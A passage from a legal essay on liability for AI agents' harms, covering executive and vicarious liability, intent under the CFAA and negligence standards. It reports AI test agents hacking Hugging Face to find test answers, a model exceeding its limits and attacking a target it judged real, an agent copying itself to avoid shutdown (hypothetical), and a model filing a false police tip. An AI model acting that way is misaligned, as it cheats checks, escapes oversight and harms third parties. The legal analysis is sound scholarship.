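Another objection is that punishment will fall on the wrong person. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and instead charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. A laboratory could give a mid-level manager the title of safety chief and blame that person for the next escape. Brandon Garrett's *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015) suggests that prosecutors also often charge no individual at all. Garrett examined agreements in which US companies avoided conviction between 2001 and 2014, and found that prosecutors had charged individuals in only about a third of the cases. Many of those charged were not senior.

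The *Park* test is a partial answer because it depends on real authority. A safety chief who could not delay a launch or obtain more staff would count as powerless, and the executive who refused those requests would be the better defendant. British banks must record in advance which senior manager is responsible for what. A frontier developer could do the same for containment, monitoring and model release, so that prosecutors would not have to reconstruct the chain of command afterward.

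Careful managers may also refuse jobs that carry a risk of prison, leaving them to less cautious people. This would be a serious problem if an executive could go to prison for an unforeseeable accident, but less so if reasonable precautions are a complete defense, as in Slabe's proposal, since careful people are the most likely to be able to prove they took them. Food and drug companies have continued to find executives since 1943, although that may be because prosecutors seldom use the doctrine.

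The hardest objection to answer is that personal liability would discourage disclosure. Much of what outsiders know about the July intrusion comes from OpenAI's own published account, including the damaging fact that its monitor would have caught the agents. An executive facing prison would have let lawyers remove that fact. A law that punished leaders would therefore need to make incident reports compulsory and treat concealment as a more serious offense than the original lapse. It could also treat executives who reported promptly more leniently.

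### Whether personal liability deters

No executive has been prosecuted over a frontier AI agent, so the evidence comes from other kinds of leaders. *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016), by the political scientists Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons, compared yearly counts of civilians deliberately killed by governments and rebel groups between 1989 and 2011 in countries with a history of civil war. Governments that had joined the court killed fewer civilians, after adjustment for other differences between countries, and investigations by the court were also associated with fewer killings. The results for rebels were weaker and mostly limited to groups that wanted international recognition.

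The ICC did not convict anyone until 2012, so any deterrence in these data came from the prospect of prosecution and the public disgrace attached to it. That is encouraging for the new offense, which Slabe expects would rarely lead to convictions. But governments that already intended to restrain their troops may have been more willing to join the ICC, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that. The study also covers every way of charging a leader, including for giving criminal orders, so it cannot isolate the effect of liability for failing to prevent crimes, which is the part that resembles an AI executive's position.

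Evidence from business is more relevant, though most of it concerns money rather than prison. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, 2021) studied banks in New England from 1867 to 1880. New England states had passed laws protecting a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for new marriages. Bankers who married after the change therefore had less to lose if their bank failed than those who had married before it. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was largest where the wife had brought a lot of property into the marriage. This is good evidence that exposure to personal financial loss makes managers more cautious, because a banker's wedding date otherwise has little to do with how he runs a bank. However, those bankers were managing a familiar risk, and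 an AI executive may not know which precaution would work.

*What Happens in Nevada?* (Michal Barzuza and David Smith, 2014) found a similar pattern in Nevada, where the law protects directors and officers from most liability. It reported that companies incorporated there were 30 to 40 percent more likely than others to publish financial results that they later had to correct. Much of this could be selection, since managers who expect trouble have a reason to choose Nevada. The paper found only some evidence that the law itself made reporting worse.

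Research on punishment itself is less favorable. Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues (2016) combined dozens of studies of corporate crime in *What Works?* and found little consistent effect from laws or punishment alone. Combinations of measures, such as inspections, penalties and advice, worked better. The studies covered offenses from pollution to tax evasion, but few tested prison for senior executives, so the review does not rule out that the threat of prison has an effect. It suggests that this threat would be more effective if inspectors regularly visited AI companies than if prosecutors had to wait for another company to notice an intrusion.

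## Employers' liability for employees, extended to AI systems

Under the doctrine of respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), an employer is vicariously liable for its employees' torts even if the employer was not at fault. Most rules that make executives personally liable, by contrast, depend on something the executive did or failed to do. A rule like respondeat superior for AI would help victims who cannot prove that a company was careless.

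### Employment, tort and scope

The claimant must prove that the wrongdoer was the defendant's employee, committed a tort, and was acting within the scope of employment when doing so. Many American courts take their definitions of these terms from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law by a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It is not binding by itself, but courts can adopt parts of it, as Arizona's Supreme Court did with section 7.07 in *Engler v. Gulf Interstate* (2012).

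Under section 7.07 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent is an employee if the principal (the party the agent acts for) has the right to control how the agent does the job, even if the principal never uses that right. Unpaid workers can qualify, so software need not earn wages. But the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons who both agree to it, and Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that current AI agents cannot give that consent. A court or legislature would therefore have to extend the doctrine by analogy.

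An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a tort. A separate problem is how a court could judge whether software was negligent.

Employees act within the scope of employment when they perform assigned work or engage in other conduct subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they pursue an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Disobedience alone does not put an act outside the scope. The previous Restatement expressly said that a forbidden act, or even a consciously criminal one, could be within it. Two cases in Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* show how fine the distinctions can be. A Wyoming carpenter who crashed on the way back from depositing his paycheck was outside the scope of his employment. A Utah security guard who crashed while getting soup during a short paid break might have been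 within it, so the court left the question to a jury.

### Independent contractors and non-delegable duties

A company is usually not liable for the torts of an independent contractor, such as an outside plumbing firm. The company buys a result and does not control how the contractor achieves it. The contractor can also insure its own business and include the cost in its price. According to Gabison and Xian, courts distinguish contractors from employees by the contract and by how much control the company exercised. The company can still be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising the contractor.

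A company that writes an AI agent's instructions, chooses its accounts and tools, and can stop it at any moment has an employer's kind of control. A company that sends a task to another firm's agent and receives a finished report is more like a contractor's customer. The way the companies had divided control would therefore determine which of them counts as the employer.

Some duties are non-delegable, meaning that a party who hires someone else to do the work remains liable if it is done carelessly. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), California's Supreme Court held a driver liable when her brakes failed because her mechanic had repaired them badly. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a school authority could owe pupils such a duty during a swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. American courts also impose such duties for especially dangerous work,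 such as blasting.

If a hospital owed its patients a non-delegable duty, it could not avoid liability by blaming a vendor's diagnostic model. The court would not have to decide whether the model resembled an employee or a contractor. But these exceptions cover only particular relationships and activities, and no court has yet extended them to hacking tests by AI agents.

### A drunken sailor and a leaked payroll

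In *Bushey v. United States*, a Coast Guard ship was under repair in a floating dry dock in Brooklyn. The repair contract gave the crew access to the ship. They reached it through the dock, according to Petersen's case brief, *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States*. One night a drunken sailor returning from shore leave turned some wheels on the dock wall. According to Judge Henry Friendly, this opened valves that flooded the tanks on one side, and the ship slid off its blocks and fell against the wall.

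In 1968 the federal appeals court held the government liable, even though operating the valves had nothing to do with the sailor's duties and he was not trying to help the Coast Guard. Judge Friendly reasoned that an enterprise should be liable for accidents characteristic of its activities, and that a crew passing through a dry dock could be expected to damage it. The government would not have been liable if the sailor had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, because anyone in the community might have done that.

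In *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020), by contrast, the UK Supreme Court held that the employer was not liable. Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, resented a disciplinary warning. In November 2013 Morrisons asked him to send its whole workforce's payroll data to its external auditors. He did so but kept a copy, which he later put online and sent anonymously to three newspapers. He went to prison, and over 5,500 employees sued Morrisons.

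The court asked whether Skelton's wrongful act was so closely connected with what he was authorized to do that it could fairly regard the act as part of his ordinary work. It held unanimously that the connection was not close enough. His job had given him the opportunity to leak the data, but that did not make his employer liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. The barristers' chambers 5RB summarizes the judgment as distinguishing employees who are furthering the employer's business, "however misguidedly", from those on a "frolic of their own".

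An AI agent that leaves its assigned task usually resembles neither man closely, because it is never off duty and has no grudge against its employer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for answers to a test that OpenAI had set them. Human employees who did the same would have been furthering their employer's business, though very misguidedly, and OpenAI would probably have been vicariously liable under either decision. OpenAI could object that cheating defeated the purpose of the test, but employees who use forbidden methods to complete an assigned task generally remain within the scope of employment.

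Vague instructions widen the scope further. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Almost any profitable scheme, honest or not, would serve that purpose.

*Morrisons* and *Bushey* would lead to different results if an agent copied itself onto a stranger's server to avoid being shut down. The copying would serve no purpose of the company running the agent, so *Morrisons* and section 7.07 suggest the company would not be vicariously liable. *Bushey* suggests it would be, if escape is a characteristic risk of running such agents. California courts apply a similarly broad test, asking whether the conduct was "so unusual or startling" that it would be unfair to treat the loss as a cost of the business.

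In *Bussard v. Minimed* (2003), which Open Casebook also reprints, a California court applied this test to a clerk who felt ill from pesticide fumes at work and hit another car while driving home. The court held that the employer could be liable. It quoted an earlier judgment's example of a worker who becomes contaminated while making radioactive fuel and later contaminates strangers at a basketball game. An employer can be liable for harm outside the workplace because the work created the risk. This reasoning fits an escaped agent well, and after the incidents of 2026 a developer would struggle to call an escape startling. The narrower test would exempt the company when its agent had stopped serving it altogether, which may be when the agent is most dangerous.

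### Control, enterprise risk and ability to pay

Courts and scholars give three main reasons for making employers pay, and some hold up better than others when the worker is software.

**Control.** An employer chooses, trains and supervises its employees, so liability gives it a reason to do these things well. A company can control software in some ways that it can't control people, such as recording every step, restricting access precisely and stopping all copies at once. But Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Threats of dismissal also don't work unless the agent responds to them as a person would. The control rationale is therefore strong for a developer like OpenAI, which had a suitable monitor and did not use it, and weaker for a business that bought access to a model it cannot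 inspect.

**Enterprise risk.** In *Bussard*, the court said that a business should absorb the costs its activities impose on others. Employees will inevitably cause accidents, and the business can insure against them and include the cost in its prices. This reasoning applies at least as well to software. If the rule covered only employees, a company could reduce its liability by replacing them with AI. Schneier (2026) warns in *AI and Liability* that companies would then have little reason to hire human writers, lawyers or doctors.

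However, the enterprise-risk rationale does not guarantee better safety. Friendly doubted that holding the shipowner liable would prevent accidents, and thought that a dock owner who had to bear the loss might put locks on its valves. The characteristic risks of a general-purpose model are also harder to identify than those of a dry dock.

**Ability to pay.** One reason to hold employers liable is that they can often pay for a serious injury, while few employees could. This reason is stronger for an AI system, which has no assets, but it fails if the company behind the system cannot pay either. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a 2026 forum post, predicted that people would set up limited-liability companies just to run their AI systems.

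### Lior's proposal

In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Anat Lior (2020) develops these reasons into a general theory that would treat AI systems as agents and hold the people or companies that use them strictly liable as principals.

Lior begins with the other analogies that scholars have suggested, including products, animals, slaves and electronic persons. In each case an AI system causes harm but cannot pay, so a human or company must be made to pay instead. Lior concludes that they all reduce to a principal, a judgment-proof agent and a victim. Liability should fall on the principal, who can train the agent, monitor it and insure against its mistakes, because the victim cannot guard against it.

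Lior prefers strict liability to negligence partly because it affects how much a company uses AI, as well as how carefully. Suppose a delivery company's robots each cause $1,000 of unavoidable injuries a year. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for these injuries and has no reason to run fewer robots. Under strict liability, the company will not run a robot that earns less than $1,000 a year after its other costs.

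Yavar Bathaee would apply vicarious liability only to AI that works autonomously in critical settings or is likely to leave others to bear the harm when it fails. Lior replies that this distinction is unclear, because opaque systems can harm outsiders in ordinary settings too.

Lior argues that an AI agent can never act outside the scope of its employment, because it exists only to serve its principal's purposes and is excessively loyal. That was easier to accept in 2020, when most commercial systems did one job. A frontier model can do thousands of jobs and may pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Lior anticipated that the analogy might fail if AI became more than a servant. The claim that victims cannot protect themselves is also too broad. Hugging Face, for instance, had left login credentials exposed, and many courts reduce damages when the victim was also careless.

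Lior concedes that the principal would technically be "primarily liable", since the AI system cannot be liable itself. This affects insurance, because a policy may cover vicarious but not primary liability. If every act is within the scope of employment and no employee has to be liable, the proposal also lacks two of the three elements of vicarious liability and is close to ordinary strict liability. Lior accepts that result and argues that strict liability is the right rule even for readers who reject the analogy.

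### Ramakrishnan's objections

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that courts should rely mainly on negligence for frontier AI, and that vicarious liability alone would leave wide gaps.

Vicarious liability may not cover harm that an AI agent causes outside its assigned task. For example, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a party, and while browsing, the agent starts an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defrauds them. If the fraud had helped the agent buy the supplies, the user and the developer might be vicariously liable. Because it did not, Ramakrishnan thinks a court would have to stretch the doctrine badly to hold either liable. A court would also have to stretch it to hold a developer liable for an open model that a user has downloaded, because the developer no longer controls the model. Ramakrishnan compares that developer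 to a charity that trains a young person who later commits a tort while working for someone else.

Under vicarious liability, a court can also end up focusing on the model when the developer was at fault. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who gets instructions for a chemical weapon by persuading a model that she needs them to defend against such a weapon. The model may have checked her story as carefully as a reasonable person would, and so committed no wrong. If the developer failed to install monitoring that would have noticed what she was doing, vicarious liability would not cover that failure.

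In another example, a user tells one chatbot something that suggests she is suicidal. A week later she asks a different chatbot on the same website about tall buildings nearby, and it answers. The second chatbot had no information about the first conversation, so it may have behaved reasonably. If the first chatbot had answered instead, the developer would have been more exposed to vicarious liability, although the developer's failure to connect the two conversations would be equally serious in both cases.

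Ramakrishnan's incentive objection concerns a developer whose model has a hacking ability that is dangerous but also has legitimate uses. The developer can train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or it can verify users' identities and give those who pass a version that helps even when there are warning signs. If the developer is liable for its model's negligence, it has a reason to choose refusals even when identity checks would prevent as much harm or more.

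Some invented numbers show why. Suppose refusals would leave ten harmful misuses a year, including two in which the model overlooked warning signs. Identity checks would leave four, but the model would have ignored warning signs in all of them. If each misuse does the same damage and the two measures cost the same, the developer's choice depends on the liability rule:

| Rule | Misuses paid for with refusals | Misuses paid for with identity checks | Cheaper for the developer |
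|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability for the model's negligence | 2 | 4 | Refusals |
| The same, plus negligence liability for omitting identity checks | 10 | 4 | Identity checks |
| Strict liability for all harm from misuse | 10 | 4 | Identity checks |

### What supporters can reply

The table suggests a reply to the incentive objection. The distortion arises because the developer pays only when the model itself behaved badly. Strict liability for all harm would remove it. Lior proposes something close to this, but few courts would make a developer pay for every crime committed with its model. The distortion also disappears if victims can sue for negligence as well and can prove that a careful developer would have checked identities.

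Ramakrishnan accepts that vicarious liability and negligence liability could operate together. In the chemical-weapon example, the victims could then sue the developer for its poor monitoring, whether or not the model was at fault. Human employers already face both kinds of claim. But negligence liability corrects the incentive only if victims can prove that the developer was careless. They often cannot prove this, which was a main reason for extending vicarious liability to AI systems.

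Supporters can answer the shopping example by adopting the broader test of scope from *Bushey* and California. The law can hold a human shopper responsible for an unrelated fraud as an independent person, but if neither the companies nor the user were responsible for an AI agent's fraud, nobody would be. Ramakrishnan objects that this would make "scope of employment" unprecedentedly broad. That is fair as a description of current law but less persuasive against a new rule designed for AI. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues that nobody can design such rules from scratch, and that agency law should adapt step by step.

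Vicarious liability would also cover some harms that negligence does not. Suppose a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauds a customer. Under American negligence law, a developer usually owes strangers no duty to protect them from purely financial loss, so the customer might get nothing from the developer, even if it tested the agent carelessly. If a store's security system wrongly locked a shopper in, the shopper might face a similar problem, because most courts allow claims for false imprisonment only if it was intentional. Ramakrishnan calls these cases "remedial black holes" and agrees that vicarious liability could provide a remedy in many of them. But vicarious liability would not make a careless testing firm, data supplier or cloud host liable, which is partly why Ramakrishnan would instead expand the duty of care in negligence.

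Another reply, from a commenter on the forum post, is that negligence liability can discourage a company from studying its models' risks, because a victim could use the results to show that the company knew of a danger. Under no-fault liability, the company would pay whether or not it knew, but it might still hesitate to publish its findings, since they could help victims prove that its model caused their losses.

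### AI output as the company's own statement

Some courts have avoided the comparison with employees by treating an AI system's output as the company's own statement.

Schneier reports that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for false AI summaries in its search results. Google had argued that users could check the information themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The summaries were new text that Google's system had written, whereas ordinary search results direct users to other people's pages.

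The potential liability is large. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10 percent of the summaries, and calculates that at more than five trillion searches a year, this would mean about 16,000 faulty summaries a second. That figure assumes that every search produces a summary. Most of the mistakes are harmless, but a Canadian fiddler, Ashley MacIsaac, sued Google in Ontario after a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

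An early example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before a tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It wrongly said that passengers could claim the discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The decision does not bind other courts, but it shows that a tribunal may need to settle few legal questions to hold a company liable when its chatbot misleads a customer.

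In both cases the company was directly liable for its own wrong, so nobody had to establish that the software was an employee, had committed a tort or had stayed within the scope of its work. Direct liability can still require fault. In Air Canada's case the fault was negligence, because the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

This approach is harder to extend from statements to actions. The forum post proposes treating everything an AI system does as the act of whoever deployed it, so the law would regard OpenAI as having hacked Hugging Face. But some torts and crimes require intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended the intrusion. Ayres and Balkin's *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* identifies this as a recurrent problem for rules that depend on intention. The forum post proposes looking for intent in the AI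 system instead, which again raises the question of whether the software itself did wrong. One commenter objected that when a dog bites someone, the owner should pay the medical bills, but the law should not treat the owner as having deliberately bitten the victim.

Even some statements are hard to classify, such as the false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police during testing. Google and Air Canada had set up their systems to give information to the public, but Anthropic had not asked its model to tell the police anything. A court could still treat the tip as Anthropic's own statement because Anthropic ran the test and let the model reach the police website. Neither the German ruling nor *Moffatt* attributes a statement to a company on those grounds alone.

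## What counts as a wrong committed by an AI system

An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee committed a tort, and a commander is liable only if a subordinate committed a crime. When an AI agent causes the harm, a court applying either doctrine has to decide whether software can commit a wrong. State responsibility largely avoids this difficulty, because a state can breach many of its international obligations without anyone intending the breach.

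### One act under three doctrines

Suppose an army at war hires a company to run hacking operations, and a general commands the company's team. The team's task is to disable an enemy radar station. Instead, the operation cuts power to a nearby hospital, and patients die.

| What cut off the power | The state | The general | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technician, on purpose | Responsible | Liable after failing to act on what the general knew or should have known | Vicariously liable if the act was within the scope of the job |
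| A technician, by carelessness | Probably responsible | Probably not liable, because the technician committed no international crime | Vicariously liable |
| An AI agent, without any human intending it | Probably responsible | Not liable, for the same reason | Not vicariously liable unless the court treats the agent's conduct as a tort |

The laws of war require states to respect and protect hospitals, and a state can breach that duty by mistake. For the few obligations that do require intent, such as the ban on genocide, the state could escape responsibility as the general does.

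The company's position changes most. If a technician pressed the wrong key, the patients' families could claim against the company without proving that its managers did anything wrong. If the company had replaced the technician with software, the families would instead have to prove the company's own negligence. Immunity for wartime conduct might block both claims, but the same difference arises in peacetime.

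### Intent in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

American prosecutors face a similar difficulty with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its broadest provision makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization, or beyond one's authorization, and obtain information from it. The act also has three offenses for damaging a computer. One requires intent to cause the damage, another requires only recklessness, and the mildest requires neither. But even the mildest requires intentional access without authorization.

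LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Paul Ohm told senators at the hearing on 30 September 2026 that AI agents were exposing gaps in the laws against cyberattacks. Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of OpenAI's tests. Johnson quotes him as saying that the result would "read like a criminal indictment". Because the intruders were AI agents, prosecutors have no human intruder to charge. They could charge criminals who sent a bot to break into a server, but nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone.

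Elimu Kajunju's argument that only the first such company can plead ignorance does not fully solve this problem. Knowing that its agents sometimes escape would usually make a company reckless, but the CFAA requires intentional access. Kajunju's argument would be stronger against a company that reran the British government's July exercise unchanged, because Mythos 5 went beyond that exercise so often that the company could be practically certain it would do so again.

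Victims can already sue under the CFAA for some losses, but only if someone violated the act, so they face the same obstacle. Ohm suggested a new right to sue developers and deployers when an AI agent commits a cyberattack.

### Ascribing intentions to AI agents

One solution is to accept that the AI agent itself had the intention. Ramakrishnan argues that an agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the sense tort law requires, whether or not it is conscious. If a model hired a hitman, a court could treat that as an intentional tort with little conceptual difficulty.

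Ramakrishnan draws on *Minds, Machines, and the Law* (2019), in which Mala Chatterjee and Jeanne Fromer discuss whether a machine can make a copy "volitionally" under copyright law. They distinguish the function of a mental state, such as guiding behavior toward a goal, from the conscious experience of having it. They argue that courts should ask whether a particular legal rule depends on conscious experience.

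Two state laws describe harmful AI conduct by comparing it to human crimes. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These include a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". New York's RAISE Act uses a similar test. Both laws rely on people being able to recognize when a model's conduct is equivalent to a crime, though neither treats the model as having committed one.

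Some recorded behavior resembles a guilty state of mind. After hacking tests in which its models had attacked real systems, Anthropic altered one transcript to include stronger signs that the target was real. Mythos 5 then recognized that an attack was more likely to hurt someone but attacked anyway, which would be reckless in a person.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, denies that the machine forms any intention. People choose what a model is trained to optimize, which data it learns from, where it is deployed and what it is asked to do. Hilbert would trace these choices and grade each party's responsibility by how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the result was. This is a sensible way to find the responsible people, but it does not establish the intent that the CFAA requires. Hilbert accepts that people rarely intend the harmful output. OpenAI's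 staff intended their models to score well on a test, which is different from intending them to enter Hugging Face's servers.

A more practical objection to ascribing intention is that the evidence may conflict. In the British case, Mythos 5's written reasoning and its answers to direct questions were inconsistent about whether the software maintainer was real. A court might find an intention to deceive a real person if it relied on the answers, but not if it relied on the written reasoning.

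### Objective standards

Ayres and Balkin assume that current AI agents have no intentions in the human sense, so they would use objective standards, which do not depend on what went on in anyone's mind. A court could presume that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ask whether the actor behaved reasonably, as courts already do with careless drivers. Ayres and Balkin apply these standards mainly to the people and companies that design and use AI agents, and argue that a business should not owe less care because it has replaced a human agent with software.

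If a store tells its sales agent to do whatever it takes to close every deal, and the agent lies to customers, a court could treat the store as having intended the lies because they were foreseeable. But that reasoning would not supply the intent needed for a prosecution under the CFAA. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell a criminal jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts.

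Vicarious liability raises a further problem, because the court has to judge the AI agent's conduct as well as the company's. Ramakrishnan accepts that a court can sometimes do this. For example, a chatbot that tells a suicidal user about tall buildings may have considered the risk and given it too little weight. But a model that reads a scan may produce a diagnosis with no reasoning that anyone can follow, so it is hard to say what carelessness would mean in its case.

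### Comparing error rates

Diamantis's *Reasonable AI* (2025) is one of a group of proposals to judge an AI system by its results. Under these proposals, the system is negligent if it performs worse than an appropriate baseline, such as the error rate of careful people doing the same work. Suppose a diagnostic model is used on 1,000 patients with cancer, 900 of whom have a common type and 100 a rare one.

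| Who reads the scans | Common type missed | Rare type missed | All cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful doctors | 72 (8%) | 18 (18%) | 90 (9%) |
| The model | 36 (4%) | 24 (24%) | 60 (6%) |
| The best rival model | 18 (2%) | 12 (12%) | 30 (3%) |

A diagnostic model makes fewer errors than careful doctors overall but more on one rare cancer. It misses a case of that cancer, and the patient sues the developer. The model was negligent if the court compares error rates for that cancer alone, but not if it compares overall error rates. The model also does worse than its best rival on both measures. Ryan Abbott, a law professor, would let AI set the standard of care once it is safer than people and practical to use in their place. Unless courts allowed some margin, this standard could make every developer negligent except the one with the best model.

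An error rate is also weak evidence about a particular error. A model with a low enough overall rate would pass the test even if it overlooked a tumor that any medical student would have seen. If the model failed, its developer might have to pay even for cancers that a careful doctor would have missed.

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that the comparison becomes circular once most doctors use the model. Let *m* be the model's error rate, *h* the error rate of doctors working without it, and *s* the share of scans on which doctors accept its answer. The profession's average error rate is *sm* + (1 − *s*)*h*, and the model exceeds that average by (1 − *s*)(*m* − *h*). Suppose a bad update doubles the model's error rate to 12 percent, 3 percentage points above that of unaided doctors. If doctors accept its answers on 90 percent of scans, its error rate is only 0.3 points above the profession's average,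 a difference few studies could detect. If they accept its answers on all scans, the difference is zero, and no error rate would be high enough to make the model negligent. The patient would have to prove that her own doctor was careless in relying on it.

A court could keep using the old error rate of unaided doctors. That would work for a while, but scans and treatments change, and eventually few doctors would still practice without AI. The old rate would also be too lenient a standard for later models.

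General-purpose systems pose a different problem because they often have no natural comparison class. Ramakrishnan imagines a household assistant that malfunctions and burns down the house, and a coding agent that is asked to replace a banned video site and fills the replacement with illegal pornography. No human professional does either job in a comparable way. Comparing the systems with other AI agents raises questions such as whether to include only agents with the same architecture, computing power or tasks. Another company may have added the tools and instructions that turned the model into an agent, and it is unclear why those additions should affect the standard for the model's developer.

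This objection is weaker when several models have taken the same test. In the British exercise, Mythos 5 went beyond its limits in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent, while the other six models together did so in one of 79 runs, or about 1 percent. Regulators could create comparison classes by requiring such tests. But they would need a test for each kind of harm, and the incidents of 2026 included several that nobody had thought to test for.

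### Liability for harm alone

A legislature could drop the requirement of a wrong and make a company pay whenever its AI system causes harm. According to LaCasse, Ohm recommended this kind of strict liability for developers and deployers at the Senate hearing, but only for serious physical injury or death connected with an AI-related cyber incident.

The limits matter because harm alone is a poor test of wrongdoing in many other settings. In the diagnostic example, strict liability would make the developer pay for all 60 missed cancers, while careful doctors would have missed 90 and paid for none. This could discourage hospitals from using the safer option.

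People and companies often cause one another financial loss and distress without doing wrong. An agent that outbids someone for an apartment has cost them money. Users who had grown attached to OpenAI's GPT-4o grieved when the company withdrew it in 2025, and Ramakrishnan warns that a general duty not to cause emotional distress could make developers liable for such decisions. A rule based on harm alone therefore best suits injury and property damage. For other losses, a court needs a way to distinguish fraud from hard bargaining.

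### Financial loss, false imprisonment and emotional distress

These other losses are also the ones negligence law protects against least. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, and a lender that relied on it lost money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because it had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants. Ramakrishnan points out that a careless developer whose model defrauds a stranger is in the same legal position as those accountants. So is a stock trader whose parrot escapes and repeats market predictions, which a stranger acts on and loses money. The usual rule treats the fraudulent model and the parrot alike, though most people would see a great difference between them.

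Most courts would also reject a negligence claim by the shopper whom a store's security system wrongly locked in, though a few have considered recognizing a duty of care in such cases.

Claims for emotional distress are more restricted than claims for physical injury. Courts allow them in a few situations, such as when the claimant sees a close relative killed or is also in physical danger. A business usually has no duty to avoid causing its customers emotional distress. In 2011 a New Jersey court rejected a negligence claim by vegetarians against a restaurant that had served them meat. If a chatbot drew a child into sexual conversations, the child might likewise have no negligence claim for the resulting distress.

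Even an intrusion into a computer can fall into such a gap. In Ramakrishnan's example, a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging or deleting anything, but the company spends heavily on investigating and securing its systems. The company generally can't recover that cost under tort law.

Vicarious liability would fill many of these gaps if courts were willing to attribute intentions to AI agents. Fraud and false imprisonment are torts when a person commits them intentionally. If a court treated an agent's conduct as the same tort, the company behind it would have to pay, even though the company's own carelessness would not have made it liable. The company would be liable in this way only if the agent was acting within the scope of its task.

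### A wider duty of care and a malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan would fill the gaps through negligence law instead. Developers would owe a duty to take reasonable care not to create and release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a comparable human took them. The duty would cover fraud by an agent but not every financial loss, and it would not apply to a programming teacher whose student later became a fraudster.

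The main argument for this duty is that the developer made the agent and its tendencies, whereas an employer only hires a person. New York's highest court moved toward such a duty in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), when it allowed victims of an investment banker's fraud to sue the bank for careless supervision. Their loss was purely financial, but the bank allegedly knew or should have known that he might commit fraud. Frontier developers have similar warnings, since their own tests have shown models deceiving people. Ramakrishnan also argues that developers' public promises to guard against such behavior should make it harder for them to deny the duty.

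The victim would still have to prove that the developer was careless, which is difficult without expert help. Many experts outside the companies used to work for them, still own shares in them or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction rule. If a model did something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, or violated a clear expectation of safety, that alone would be enough evidence of carelessness to send the case to a jury. The jury could find for the victim on that evidence, but the developer could respond with evidence of its precautions. Many states already have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction.

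This rule uses the comparison with humans better than vicarious liability does. The court doesn't have to find that the software was guilty of anything, only that it behaved in a way that careful developers usually prevent. But the court still has to interpret that behavior, because a false statement is fraud only if the speaker knew it was false. If the court assumes the guilty state of mind, every invented fact looks like a lie, and if it requires proof, the parties must again argue about what the model intended. The rule also offers little help to the cancer patient, because a missed diagnosis would not be a crime or intentional tort for a doctor, and nobody can reasonably expect a model to find every tumor.

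### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to make up sample tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages was about the murder and had a form for tips.

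The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) also quotes Anthropic's account of the model's instructions. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam, and investigators never received it.

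Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites among the unintended actions of the company's models, and reports that the cases the company has found had minimal real-world impact.

A person who did this could be guilty of a crime. Pennsylvania law prohibits pretending to give the police information about an offense when one knows that one has none. The four solutions lead to different results:

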